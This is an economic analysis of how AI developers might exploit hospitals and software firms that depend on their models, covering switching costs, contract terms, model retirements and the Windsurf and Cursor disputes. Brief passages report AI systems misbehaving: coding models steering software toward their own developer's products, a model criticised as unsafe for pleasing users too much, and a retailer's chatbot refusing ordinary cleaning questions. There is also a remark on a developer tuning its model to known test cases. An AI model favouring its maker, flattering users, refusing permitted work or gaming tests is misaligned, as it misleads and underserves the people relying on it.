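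Price is the main attraction of Chinese open models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments suppliers bill for), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. An analyst at OpenRouter said in July 2026 that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to 凤凰网, which also relayed an estimate that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones. Later that month, Kimi K3 ranked third on a composite index of benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga. Running the whole index cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller saving than the analyst described.

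A cheaper rival reduces how much a developer can raise its charges. Suppose an open-weight model would do the triage job equally well for $150,000 a year less, and the assistant has three years left to run. Switching would cost the hospital group $600,000 and save it $450,000 over those years, so the current developer could charge at most $150,000 more in total before the group would do better to leave. If the rival saved more than $200,000 a year, the group would save money by switching immediately, even if the current developer didn't raise its charges.

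Falling prices can also hide a hold-up. If every rival halves its price and the hospital's developer does not, a hospital that depends on that developer pays more than it would if it could switch, even though its bill has not gone up.

An open-weight model also protects its user from obsolescence. The hospital could keep running the same copy, and its prompts and thresholds would stay valid, until it decided to change. It would not need its own machines, because several cloud companies can host the same weights. Taboga points out that because no single seller controlled R1, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for it.

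The hospital would have to do more of the safety work itself, however. A file of weights comes with no engineers to investigate faults and no promise to pay for them. Taboga argues that hospitals, banks and public bodies often want a supplier that they can hold liable, which seems to conflict with Kulp's report that open-weight models are more popular in regulated industries. Both may be right, because a regulated company with strong engineers may value control over its data, while one without them needs a supplier that will help when something goes wrong. Moonshot AI has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can take unexpected actions when a request is ambiguous, so a hospital that switched to save money might have to spend some of the savings on new safeguards.

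### Cheap migration and costly approval

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI agents to push the cost of changing models towards zero by moving data, testing connections and running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. They make an exception for areas where mistakes are very expensive, such as finance and healthcare. There, they argue, a system of checks that has satisfied regulators becomes "exceptionally sticky". Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure what any hospital spent on changing models.

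The effect on hold-up depends on which costs the agents reduce. Suppose the hospital group's switching costs consist of rewriting and testing, which agents can do, and clinical review and approval, which they can't. If agents cut the cost of rewriting and testing by 90%, the figures change as follows.

| | Same developer's new version | Rival's model | Extra cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and testing today | $160,000 | $350,000 | $190,000 |
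| Review and approval | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total today** | **$360,000** | **$600,000** | **$240,000** |
| **Total with agents** | **$216,000** | **$285,000** | **$69,000** |

Approval is now most of the cost of any change of model, but it does little to tie the group to its developer, because the group has to pay for most of it even if it stays with that developer. Strict approval rules strengthen the developer's position mainly while the old version is still running, because the group could then avoid the $285,000 by keeping that version. They would also strengthen it if a regulator accepted a light check for an upgrade but required a full one for a new supplier.

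Some of the work of reviewing one model can be reused for others. Three people at Verint graded 146 answers by hand to check how far they could trust their automatic scoring. Casey and colleagues say this grading has to be done only once for each set of tests and can then be used for other models. But Verint vets every candidate model from scratch for bias, privacy, licensing and other business risks.

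AI agents may create new ties. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether coding models build software around their own developer's products. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's ecosystem in 76% of runs and usually kept to it in the files it wrote afterwards. GPT-5.4 chose OpenAI's in 27%, and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba's in fewer than 5%. If a hospital asked its developer's agent to prepare a switch to another developer, the resulting software might still depend on the original developer's products.

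A hospital that uses one developer's models both to do the work and to check it might get unreliable safety checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system can share the blind spots of the system it checks, and they recommend using models of different origins for the two tasks. A hospital that followed this advice would already know a second developer's model well, which would make it easier to leave the first developer.

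Catalini and colleagues advise most firms to rent the model but own the checks on it. If the hospital group holds the test cases, the review records and the evidence behind its approval, it can reuse much of this material with a rival developer. If it buys a finished triage product and the developer keeps that evidence, the group may have to restart its safety case when it switches, even if an agent could replace the software over a weekend.

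## What do contracts leave open, and what safeguards do they offer?

How much a developer can take from a hospital that relies on it depends on what their contract lets the developer change. A small clinic usually accepts the published terms online, while a large hospital group may sign an order with its own terms. Both start from a standard document, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's Services Agreement.

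### The published terms of OpenAI and Anthropic

The comparison below uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes several of the same clauses from a version dated 1 January 2026, including the customer's right to leave if an update removes important functions. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages.

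| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes | 14 days after posting | 30 days after posting, or possibly sooner if Anthropic notifies the customer directly |
| Ending the contract | Mainly for an uncorrected breach or insolvency | Either side at any time, with 30 days' notice from Anthropic |
| Suspension | Legal duty, rule-breaking or a security emergency | Similar grounds, plus a material rise in Anthropic's costs or the loss of a vendor |
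| Changes to usage rules | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material, otherwise on posting | 30 days after posting, or at once if the law changes |
| Warranty on behaviour | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims about its application, its content or its breaches | Claims about its data or its breaches of the usage rules |
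| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Sharing of incidents | A security audit report once a year, on request | No equivalent |

These terms don't fix what the hospital group will pay next year, so the return on its $600,000 of fitted work is uncertain. A price rise can take effect within weeks, but a formal dispute takes longer because Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for informal talks before either side can start arbitration, and OpenAI's allow 60.

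Published prices give dependent customers some protection, because a developer that charges everyone the same rate can't raise it for one hospital without also raising it for customers that are free to leave. This protection is weaker for an old model version, since the customers still using it may be those who would find it hardest to switch.

The liability cap also removes most of the protection that damages for breach of contract would offer. Suppose the group pays $240,000 a year in fees, and a breach by the developer forces it to spend $600,000 to move to a rival. The cap would limit its claim to $240,000. Anthropic's terms also exclude the cost of buying a substitute service, so the group might recover much less.

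A patient harmed by the assistant might sue both the hospital and the developer. Under OpenAI's agreement, the hospital would have to cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim would concern the hospital's application. Both developers also make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit the customer's purpose. These terms give the hospital a strong reason to build filters and have nurses review the answers. The developer still has a reputation to protect, but it has little contractual reason to do safety work for that hospital.

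OpenAI does attach one reward to safety measures: protection against intellectual property claims over the model's output. Under its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, a customer loses this protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The protection would not cover a claim over a missed heart attack. The terms also describe the services as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Eleven days after the update, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced healthcare versions of four models, with supporting software "tailored to clinical questions".

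Neither developer promises in these terms to tell its customers about a newly discovered fault in a model. Both may use a customer's feedback without paying for it, so a hospital that spends a week documenting how the model misreads chest pain has no right to any share of the developer's gains from the report.

### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Developers usually let customers choose a fixed version of a model, which the developer doesn't retrain. OpenAI also offers chat-latest, a name that points to whichever model its chatbot currently uses, but it recommends other models for products in regular use. A hospital that built on chat-latest could find that its filters were suddenly screening a different model's answers.

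Even when the model version is fixed, the software around it can change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company has removed temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from the latest version of its API. Anthropic's newer models already rejected any value but the default. A hospital that had lowered the temperature to make answers more consistent would have to try to do so through its instructions to the model instead.

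Providers also eventually retire fixed versions. The notice they give varies across OpenAI's current policy, Google Cloud's description of its model versions, and the *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells other firms' models.

| Supplier | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model longer |
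| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Lists an earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch |
| Google Cloud | Announces the date once the next stable version is out | Blocks new access one month before retirement |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's own schedule instead |

The software company Tursio took a couple of months to change models for the first time. Sixty days would barely have covered that, even though Tursio did not need clinical approval.

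Suppliers can also shorten these periods. In the 2024 version of *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models, and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sold under that policy, but when Anthropic announced its retirement in August 2025, customers got 76 days' notice. The guaranteed date had already passed, so Anthropic kept its promise about availability but not the one about notice.

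OpenAI's record is mixed too. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. It may have relied on the policy's exception for safety or compliance, or put these versions in a different category, but it gave no reason in its notice. A customer titled a complaint on the OpenAI Developer Community forum "without required notice". Between August and November 2026, OpenAI also cut the minimum notice for image models from six months to three.

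Buying through a cloud company can lengthen or shorten the time a model is available. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4 directly in June 2026, while Databricks, another reseller, kept selling it until October. But Databricks also announced that from 19 November it would redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. For a triage assistant, failure may be safer, because it would send patients to the telephone line instead of to a model the hospital had never tested.

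Developers can also withdraw the safety tools they host. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told customers in June 2026 that it would close Evals, its platform for building and running tests, at the end of November. It recommended another tool and published a migration guide. The notice was reasonable, but a hospital that had kept its only test library in Evals would have had to move it to keep testing a model that had not changed.

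### What large customers can negotiate

Most of these terms are defaults. Anthropic's published rates apply "unless otherwise agreed", and a signed order overrides OpenAI's standard agreement wherever the two conflict. Later changes to OpenAI's terms generally don't affect an order the customer has already signed, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a new service. A large hospital group could therefore negotiate a fixed price and protection from new usage rules, which a clinic that accepted the standard terms online would not have.

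Large public buyers can obtain some changes to a developer's terms. Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft include the version of its data-processing rules in force when the order began. Under those rules, federal bodies have to comply only with federal law. These changes are modest and concern data more than the model's behaviour.

Negotiated terms can also make a customer more dependent. A hospital might get a discount by committing to a minimum spend, a commitment it normally can't cancel. Under OpenAI's agreement, the unpaid part becomes due at once if the contract ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The same agreement lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but the customer must decide within five business days. It is unclear whether leaving for this reason would count as "cause". Five business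 days is also too short for a hospital to find out whether an update has made triage worse.

Outsiders know little about what else large customers obtain. OpenAI's agreement bars either side from making public statements about it without permission, and other companies probably have similar terms.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of AI supply chains, warns that model providers can impose "opaque or non-negotiable terms" and leave their customers with the reputational and regulatory risk. It attributes this to weak competition, arguing that customers with few alternatives can't demand a fairer split of liability. This account fits the standard terms well, but it is based on reasoning about market structure and a stylised healthcare example, not on a count of clauses in actual contracts. Weak competition may be only part of the explanation. Even in a competitive market,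 a developer might refuse to insure thousands of uses it can't observe, or charge a lot to do so.

### Why safety is hard to write into a contract

A hospital would like the developer to promise that the model is safe for triage. The first obstacle is that safety depends on how the model is used. A model that always recommends seeing a doctor might be safe on a general health website but useless in a triage queue, where it wouldn't separate urgent cases from the rest. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives the example of a shop's chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products because the model's provider treats the topic as dangerous. The shop would consider these refusals a defect, even though the provider would think its safeguard was working.

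Serious failures are also rare, which makes a numerical promise hard to check. Suppose the contract allows the assistant to miss at most one emergency in 1,000. Even if it missed none, the hospital would need about 3,000 emergencies to be 95% confident that the true rate was within the limit. If the true rate were twice the limit, the assistant would miss six of 3,000 emergencies on average, but it would have a 15% chance of missing three or fewer and so appearing to comply. An assistant exactly at the limit would have an 8% chance of missing six or more. An arbitrator relying on the number of misses could therefore easily punish an honest developer or excuse a careless one.

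The firms may also dispute whose fault a failure was. The model may have misinterpreted a symptom, possibly because the hospital's instructions were confusing, or a nurse may have ignored the warning. The deployer can blame an update to the model, while the developer can blame how the deployer built the model into its product. The study of AI supply chains describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which an injured person may go from one support desk to another without getting help. An arbitrator would need detailed records from both firms to determine fault, and even those might not be enough.

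A contract is much easier to write about things an arbitrator can check. For example, the two firms could agree that the developer will keep a version running until a given date, give notice of any change, and run 500 of the hospital's test cases on each new version before releasing it. However, a developer that knew the 500 cases could tune its model to them, so the hospital would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

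### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers to share some of the information that their contracts leave out. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration and the kinds of data used in training. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

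For high-risk products, Article 25 also requires the company responsible for the product and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital's assistant would probably qualify.

Article 25 is not yet in force for such products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A triage assistant that also counts as a medical device might fall under the later date.

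These duties would make it harder for a developer to withhold essential safety information as a bargaining tactic. But neither article regulates what the developer may charge for its help, how soon it may retire a model, or who pays for retesting. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to every hospital that uses the model.

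### Notice, price commitments and a second supplier

A longer notice period reduces what a developer can demand. Suppose the assistant is worth $50,000 a month to the hospital group after fees, has several years left to run, and would take six months to rebuild on a rival's model. If the developer could end the service with one month's notice, a group that refused its demands would go five months without an assistant. That would cost $250,000 on top of the $600,000 for the new integration, so the developer could demand up to $850,000. With six months' notice, the maximum falls to $600,000.

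A price commitment protects the return on the group's work more directly, but it has to cover the model's replacements too. A three-year fixed price for one version is worth little if the developer retires that version after fourteen months. The group would also need to track its cost per patient, since a new model may use more tokens to answer the same question.

Because AI prices have been falling, a price ceiling is usually better for the customer than a fixed price. The group could also ask to pay no more than similar customers do, as General Motors did with Fisher Body. The developer then couldn't charge the group more just because it was dependent, but could still raise everyone's price if computing costs rose. Formal models also compare fee commitments with rules that make it easier for customers to leave.

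A second supplier reduces the group's dependence on the developer without relying on anyone's promise. The group could prepare one without running two complete assistants. It could run its test library on a rival's model every few months, keep draft instructions for that model, and obtain some of the approvals in advance. If $200,000 of preparation cut the cost of leaving from $600,000 to $400,000, the most the developer could demand would also fall by $200,000. Whether the preparation is worth the money depends on how likely such a demand is, but it would also help during an outage.

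OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms let customers own the model's outputs, so the hospital group can take its logs to a rival developer if it has kept copies. But both companies restrict the use of those outputs to train competing models. OpenAI makes an exception for models that classify data, as long as the customer doesn't sell or distribute them, so the hospital group could train its own safety filter on OpenAI's outputs. It is less clear whether it could train an open-weight triage model as a standby, because that depends on what counts as competing.

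Audit rights help protect deployers from concealment, but not from open price rises. If a developer might hide a fault, the hospital would benefit from access to the developer's test results and records of changes. OpenAI's yearly audit report covers security, which matters for patient data, but it contains little information about how well the model recognises a stroke.

Developers and deployers can rely on good relationships as well as formal terms. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a review of 191 articles on information systems outsourcing, which found that detailed contracts and good relationships each contributed to success.

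### Building in-house and common ownership

AI coding tools have made it cheaper for a hospital to write its own software instead of buying a finished product. Klotz argues that this gives a firm less independence than it appears to, because the firm owns the code but still relies on an outside company's AI. In Williamson's terms, the result is a hybrid of market and firm. The argument is conceptual, but it describes the triage assistant well, because the hospital group built it and still depends on the developer. To remove that dependence, the group would also need a model it could keep running by itself, such as an open-weight one.

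Common ownership is the classic remedy for hold-up, but it is hard to apply here. No hospital group is likely to buy a frontier developer. A developer could buy a company that makes triage software, but that company's staff might then have less reason to invest, as in Grossman and Hart's coal-mine example. Rival triage companies that used the same model would also have reason to worry that the developer would favour its own product.

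Developers can get some of the benefits of integration without buying another company. If OpenAI tests and maintains a healthcare version for all its medical customers, each hospital has less tailoring to do. OpenAI also has more reason to invest in work that serves them all. The drawback for the hospital is that the developer would own more of the safety system and the knowledge of how it works.

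### When a promise of stability conflicts with a safety fix

Most of these safeguards are meant to make the developer's future behaviour more predictable. But a developer may discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, or that attackers have found a way around its protections. A contract that required the developer to keep the model unchanged for two years could then harm patients.

Developers retire many models for commercial reasons, so the conflict arises less often than it might seem. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that retirement creates safety risks. For commercial retirements, longer notice mainly costs money, so the two firms can negotiate over who pays. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity is one way to do this.

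When the model really is unsafe, the best time to replace it depends on how bad the fault is. Suppose a newly discovered fault causes the assistant to miss two emergencies a month, and testing the replacement would take six weeks. Waiting for the test would mean three missed emergencies. If an untested replacement has a one-in-five chance of a new fault that would cause ten misses before anyone noticed, switching immediately would mean two misses on average, so the hospital should switch. If the known fault caused only one miss a month, waiting would mean 1.5 misses and would be safer. The hospital could also turn the assistant off for six weeks, which might be safer than either option if its telephone line could handle the extra calls.

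No fixed notice period suits all these cases, so the contract needs an exception for safety. OpenAI's policy has one, and Anthropic's rights to suspend service or end a contract give it similar freedom. But the developer usually decides whether the exception applies. A developer that wanted to move its customers to a more expensive model could call the old one unsafe, and a hospital would find it hard to prove otherwise.

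Making the developer compensate customers for every early withdrawal would discourage false alarms, but also justified withdrawals. If 500 customers each had to spend $360,000 on moving to the new version, full compensation would cost the developer $180 million, giving it a strong reason to play down a real fault. Full compensation would also encourage hospitals to tailor too much work to a model that might be withdrawn, as in the earlier example of guaranteed access.

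A better contract might leave the developer free to withdraw the model at once but prevent it from profiting by doing so. The developer would have to explain the fault, share its test results, offer the replacement at no more than the old price, and provide engineers to help with retesting. It would also have to withdraw the faulty version from its own products and from every customer using it for the same purpose. Under these terms, a developer would gain little by declaring a false emergency to raise its revenue.

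Even this would not fully protect patients, because both firms may prefer to keep an unsafe model. Retesting is expensive, and customers can be attached to a model for reasons unrelated to its safety. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred it, and later set a retirement date of 13 February 2026. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the model was unsafe because it was so good at pleasing people, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. A hospital has better reason to be attached to a model it has tested on thousands of cases, but it could still underestimate a fault that its tests don't cover. So the power to stop an unsafe model can't belong only to the two firms that profit from it. The AI Act gives public authorities some power to have dangerous systems and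 models withdrawn, regardless of the contract between developer and deployer.

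## Have developers exploited customers that depend on them?

There is little evidence that developers have used a customer's dependence to get a better deal from it, although their published terms leave them plenty of room to do so. In the best-documented disputes, a developer decided to stop selling to a firm that a rival was buying. Company statements and press coverage of these disputes don't show any effect on safety work.

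Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Had the customer already sunk money into work that would lose value with another developer?
2. Did the developer then change the terms or the access?
3. Did the developer gain part of the quasi-rent, the return that the customer would lose by leaving?
4. Was there guile, such as a lie, a concealed fact or a broken promise?

A hold-up requires a yes to the first three but can happen without guile.

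### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and in 2025 some of its features ran on Anthropic's Claude models. In early June that year, Anthropic told the company that it was cutting off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for three of those models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which gives Windsurf's side. (Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf the following month.)

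Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other suppliers, but not enough at such short notice. It removed free users' direct access to Claude and let them connect with their own Anthropic keys instead, paying Anthropic themselves. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to attract users.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Techzine (2025) pointed out that, as far as anyone publicly knew, Windsurf was still independent. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

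The shortage can't explain why Anthropic picked Windsurf. The American Bazaar reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin all seemed to have direct access to the newer Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Those tools compete with Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, as Windsurf does. The obvious difference was Windsurf's prospective owner. But the two reasons are compatible, because a supplier that has to ration capacity may well start with a customer it expects to lose.

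Windsurf had probably sunk some money into work specific to Claude, but perhaps not much. The company said in a statement that "it is not hard to build a model wrapper" and that its product's value lay elsewhere. An executive later told TechTalks, in *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), that usage had not dropped significantly during the cut-off. But the company had good reason to reassure its users, and the same executive called restored access their "#1 request and frustration".

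Windsurf's access clearly changed, but there is no sign that Anthropic took part of Windsurf's quasi-rent by getting better terms for itself. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay throughout, and a developer that wanted a larger share of the return would have named a price. Anthropic may have gained in other ways, by freeing capacity and by turning some of Windsurf's users into direct customers. There is also little sign of guile, since Kaplan gave the reason openly and Windsurf complained about the short notice without alleging a breach of contract.

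The way the dispute ended also counts against hold-up. Cognition announced on 14 July that it would buy Windsurf, and its chief executive promised users "full access to the latest Claude models", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). Two days later, all paying users had Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have charged more than before, but Windsurf's offers to pay had failed in June, and the problem was solved within days once Windsurf had a different buyer.

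None of these accounts shows that Windsurf tested or monitored its product less because of the cut-off. But a cut-off like this could have that effect, because a firm with safety checks tailored to Claude would have had less than a week to redo them before steering its users to Gemini.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI also said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would withhold future models, including its forthcoming Astra. The 76 days' notice was the most that the contract allowed. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model.

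OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter had breached an agreement after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Personal hostility may also have played a part. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

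Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said on X that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had an interest in playing down the loss, and many people on social media did not believe him. But Cursor had good alternatives. It already offered Claude and Gemini, and it had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. The share of traffic may still understate the damage, since some customers choose a tool like Cursor because it offers every leading model.

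After nearly four years of working with OpenAI, Cursor must have had some prompts, tests and know-how fitted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI changed Cursor's access under a clause that let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. This differs from most of the hold-ups described earlier, in which the stronger firm exploits a gap in the contract, because the two firms had foreseen a change of ownership and written down what OpenAI could do. SpaceX could therefore have allowed for the risk before it paid $60 billion for Cursor.

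Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". If the two firms had such an understanding, OpenAI's decision might count as lawful opportunism in Wathne and Heide's sense. The clause on ownership suggests that OpenAI's neutrality always had limits. OpenAI showed no obvious guile, because it announced its reasons and the date.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI gained part of Cursor's quasi-rent. OpenAI gave up Cursor's payments and did not publicly ask for a better deal. But according to an OpenAI help page, users could keep using its models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI key and paying OpenAI's API prices, or by installing Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Either choice would make them direct customers of OpenAI. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex for the same reason.

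OpenAI then changed course. On 3 December, three weeks after the planned shut-off, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that a new deal with SpaceX kept OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build.

From outside, a hold-up would look like a threat to leave followed by a new contract, and a compliance dispute that ended with the customer accepting stricter checks would look much the same. If SpaceX agreed to a higher price for the same access, that would suggest hold-up, while if it accepted new controls on the use of the models' outputs, that would suggest enforcement. In either case, if Truell's figure was roughly right, SpaceX was a hard customer to exploit.

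OpenAI said it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly so that an integration "provides for safety at scale", and that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers use them. But it did not describe any safety work that either company had cut back, before the dispute or because of it.

European law gives customers in this position little help. Constantin observes that the EU's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers that leave their provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

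### Hold-up, refusal and enforcement

Asking what would persuade the developer to resume supply helps to separate these disputes from hold-ups.

| Conduct | What the developer wants | What would restore supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | A larger share of the customer's return | More money or another concession |
| Refusal to supply a rival | A weaker competitor | A different owner |
| Enforcement of usage rules | Compliance | Evidence that the customer follows the rules |

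Windsurf's case looks like a refusal, while Cursor's combines refusal with enforcement. The two are hard to separate in Cursor's case because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A coding tool produces many answers about writing, debugging and reviewing software, and IDC argues that these could have been valuable training data for Grok. A developer could therefore worry about a customer that owns a competing model even before the customer breaks any rule.

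Asking users to connect their own keys would help OpenAI trace misuse, because it would have a contract with each user. It would also bring OpenAI more direct business. Either motive would lead OpenAI to act the same way, so we can't tell from its conduct which mattered more.

A refusal can still discourage fitted safety work, and the customer can lose more than in a hold-up, because filters that work with only one model become worthless. In the earlier worked example, a deployer that expected a one-in-ten chance of losing access before it could use its work would put in 10.8 units of effort instead of 12. That is the same reduction as in a hold-up where a fifth of the work's value is specific and the firms split the gain equally. Longer notice or the right to buy the same model through a cloud company would help against this risk, but a price commitment would not.

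Some deployers face more risk than others. Hospitals do not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a frontier developer is unlikely to buy one. A start-up that sells triage software to many hospitals is more exposed, because a developer could buy it, and a rival developer might then withdraw the model that the hospitals' software runs on.

### Rationing, closures and price rises

A price rise aimed at a dependent customer is harder to detect than a public cut-off. The firms may negotiate it privately when a contract comes up for renewal, and confidentiality clauses discourage both from disclosing it. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such price rises are rare.

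The nearest documented example is a change to Anthropic's subscriptions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had removed Claude Code from cheap plans, banned some corporate accounts and made Claude worse for its users. For a small firm that had built its working methods around Claude Code, the removal amounted to a price rise.

The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that a shortage of computing power may explain these changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold. If a shortage was the cause, Anthropic was rationing computing power among all its customers rather than singling out those that would find it hardest to leave.

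If new customers faced the same limits as those already dependent on Claude, scarcity would explain the changes better than hold-up.

A fall in quality could matter more for safety than a rise in price. If a developer saved computing power by making a model less thorough and didn't tell its customers, they would still be relying on tests of the earlier, better version. Concealing the change would be guile, but The Pragmatic Engineer's account does not establish that Anthropic concealed such a change or that any customer's safety work suffered.

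Sometimes a supplier closes a service altogether. GitHub Models, from the Microsoft-owned software platform GitHub, let customers reach many companies' models through one interface. GitHub (2026) announced the closure on 1 July and shut the service on 30 July, even for active customers, and recommended a Microsoft service as a replacement. Customers had to rebuild their connections at short notice, but they could buy many of the same models elsewhere, so their prompts and filters probably kept most of their value. Microsoft had little leverage over them, because they had to move in any case. GitHub did not mention any effect on safety checks in its notice.

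### The June 2026 withdrawal

A customer can also lose a model when the developer has done nothing opportunistic. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

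Customers that had built work around those models could not use that work for 19 days. This was a supply failure rather than a hold-up, because Anthropic did not choose the change and had no evident way to profit from it. If the hospital group's assistant, worth $50,000 a month after fees, had run only on one of those models, the group would have lost about $32,000, and none of that money would have gone to Anthropic.

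The distinction affects which safeguards are worth buying. Neither a price commitment nor a clause punishing Anthropic for bad faith would have helped in June. A tested second model or a staffed telephone line would have protected patients whatever the cause of the outage. Lawfare's account doesn't show whether customers later improved their fallbacks or did less work tailored to one developer.

### When customers and partners have the upper hand

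Large customers can put pressure on developers too. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties with it. Anthropic said it would sue, and Drew (2026), in *AI Agenda*, judged its legal case strong. The department's decision resembles a refusal to supply, except that the buyer is the one refusing to deal. It would be a hold-up only if the department had exploited something Anthropic had built specially for it. Still, a buyer powerful enough to damage a developer's other business might use that threat to persuade it to relax its limits on dangerous uses, which could reduce safety even if the developer spent just as much on it.

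Cloud companies have a different kind of leverage, because developers need their computing power and sometimes share technology with them. *Cognition acquires Windsurf after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI's bid for Windsurf failed over concerns that Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud partner, might get access to Windsurf's technology. SiliconANGLE reports only that Windsurf declined the offer. If the first account is right, this case fits hold-up theory better than the others, since the firms gave up an investment because a partner might have shared the return. But the investment was a takeover, and there is no evidence that Microsoft made any threat or that safety work was at stake.

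Computing power may also explain why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Anthropic had banned xAI's developers from using Claude in January 2026, but by May it was renting substantial computing capacity from SpaceX, as The Pragmatic Engineer reports. When SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic kept supplying it, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC thinks access to SpaceX's computers is a plausible reason. Even without a threat from SpaceX, both companies had a reason to continue because each could hurt the other by withdrawing.

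The clearest breach in these disputes was by a customer. Musk admitted under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, which OpenAI's terms prohibit. Breaking an explicit term is blatant opportunism, and it would also be deceitful if xAI hid it from OpenAI. But it is not hold-up, because OpenAI had not built its models specially for xAI, and xAI did not threaten to leave to get a better price. xAI copied part of the value of an asset that served all of OpenAI's customers.

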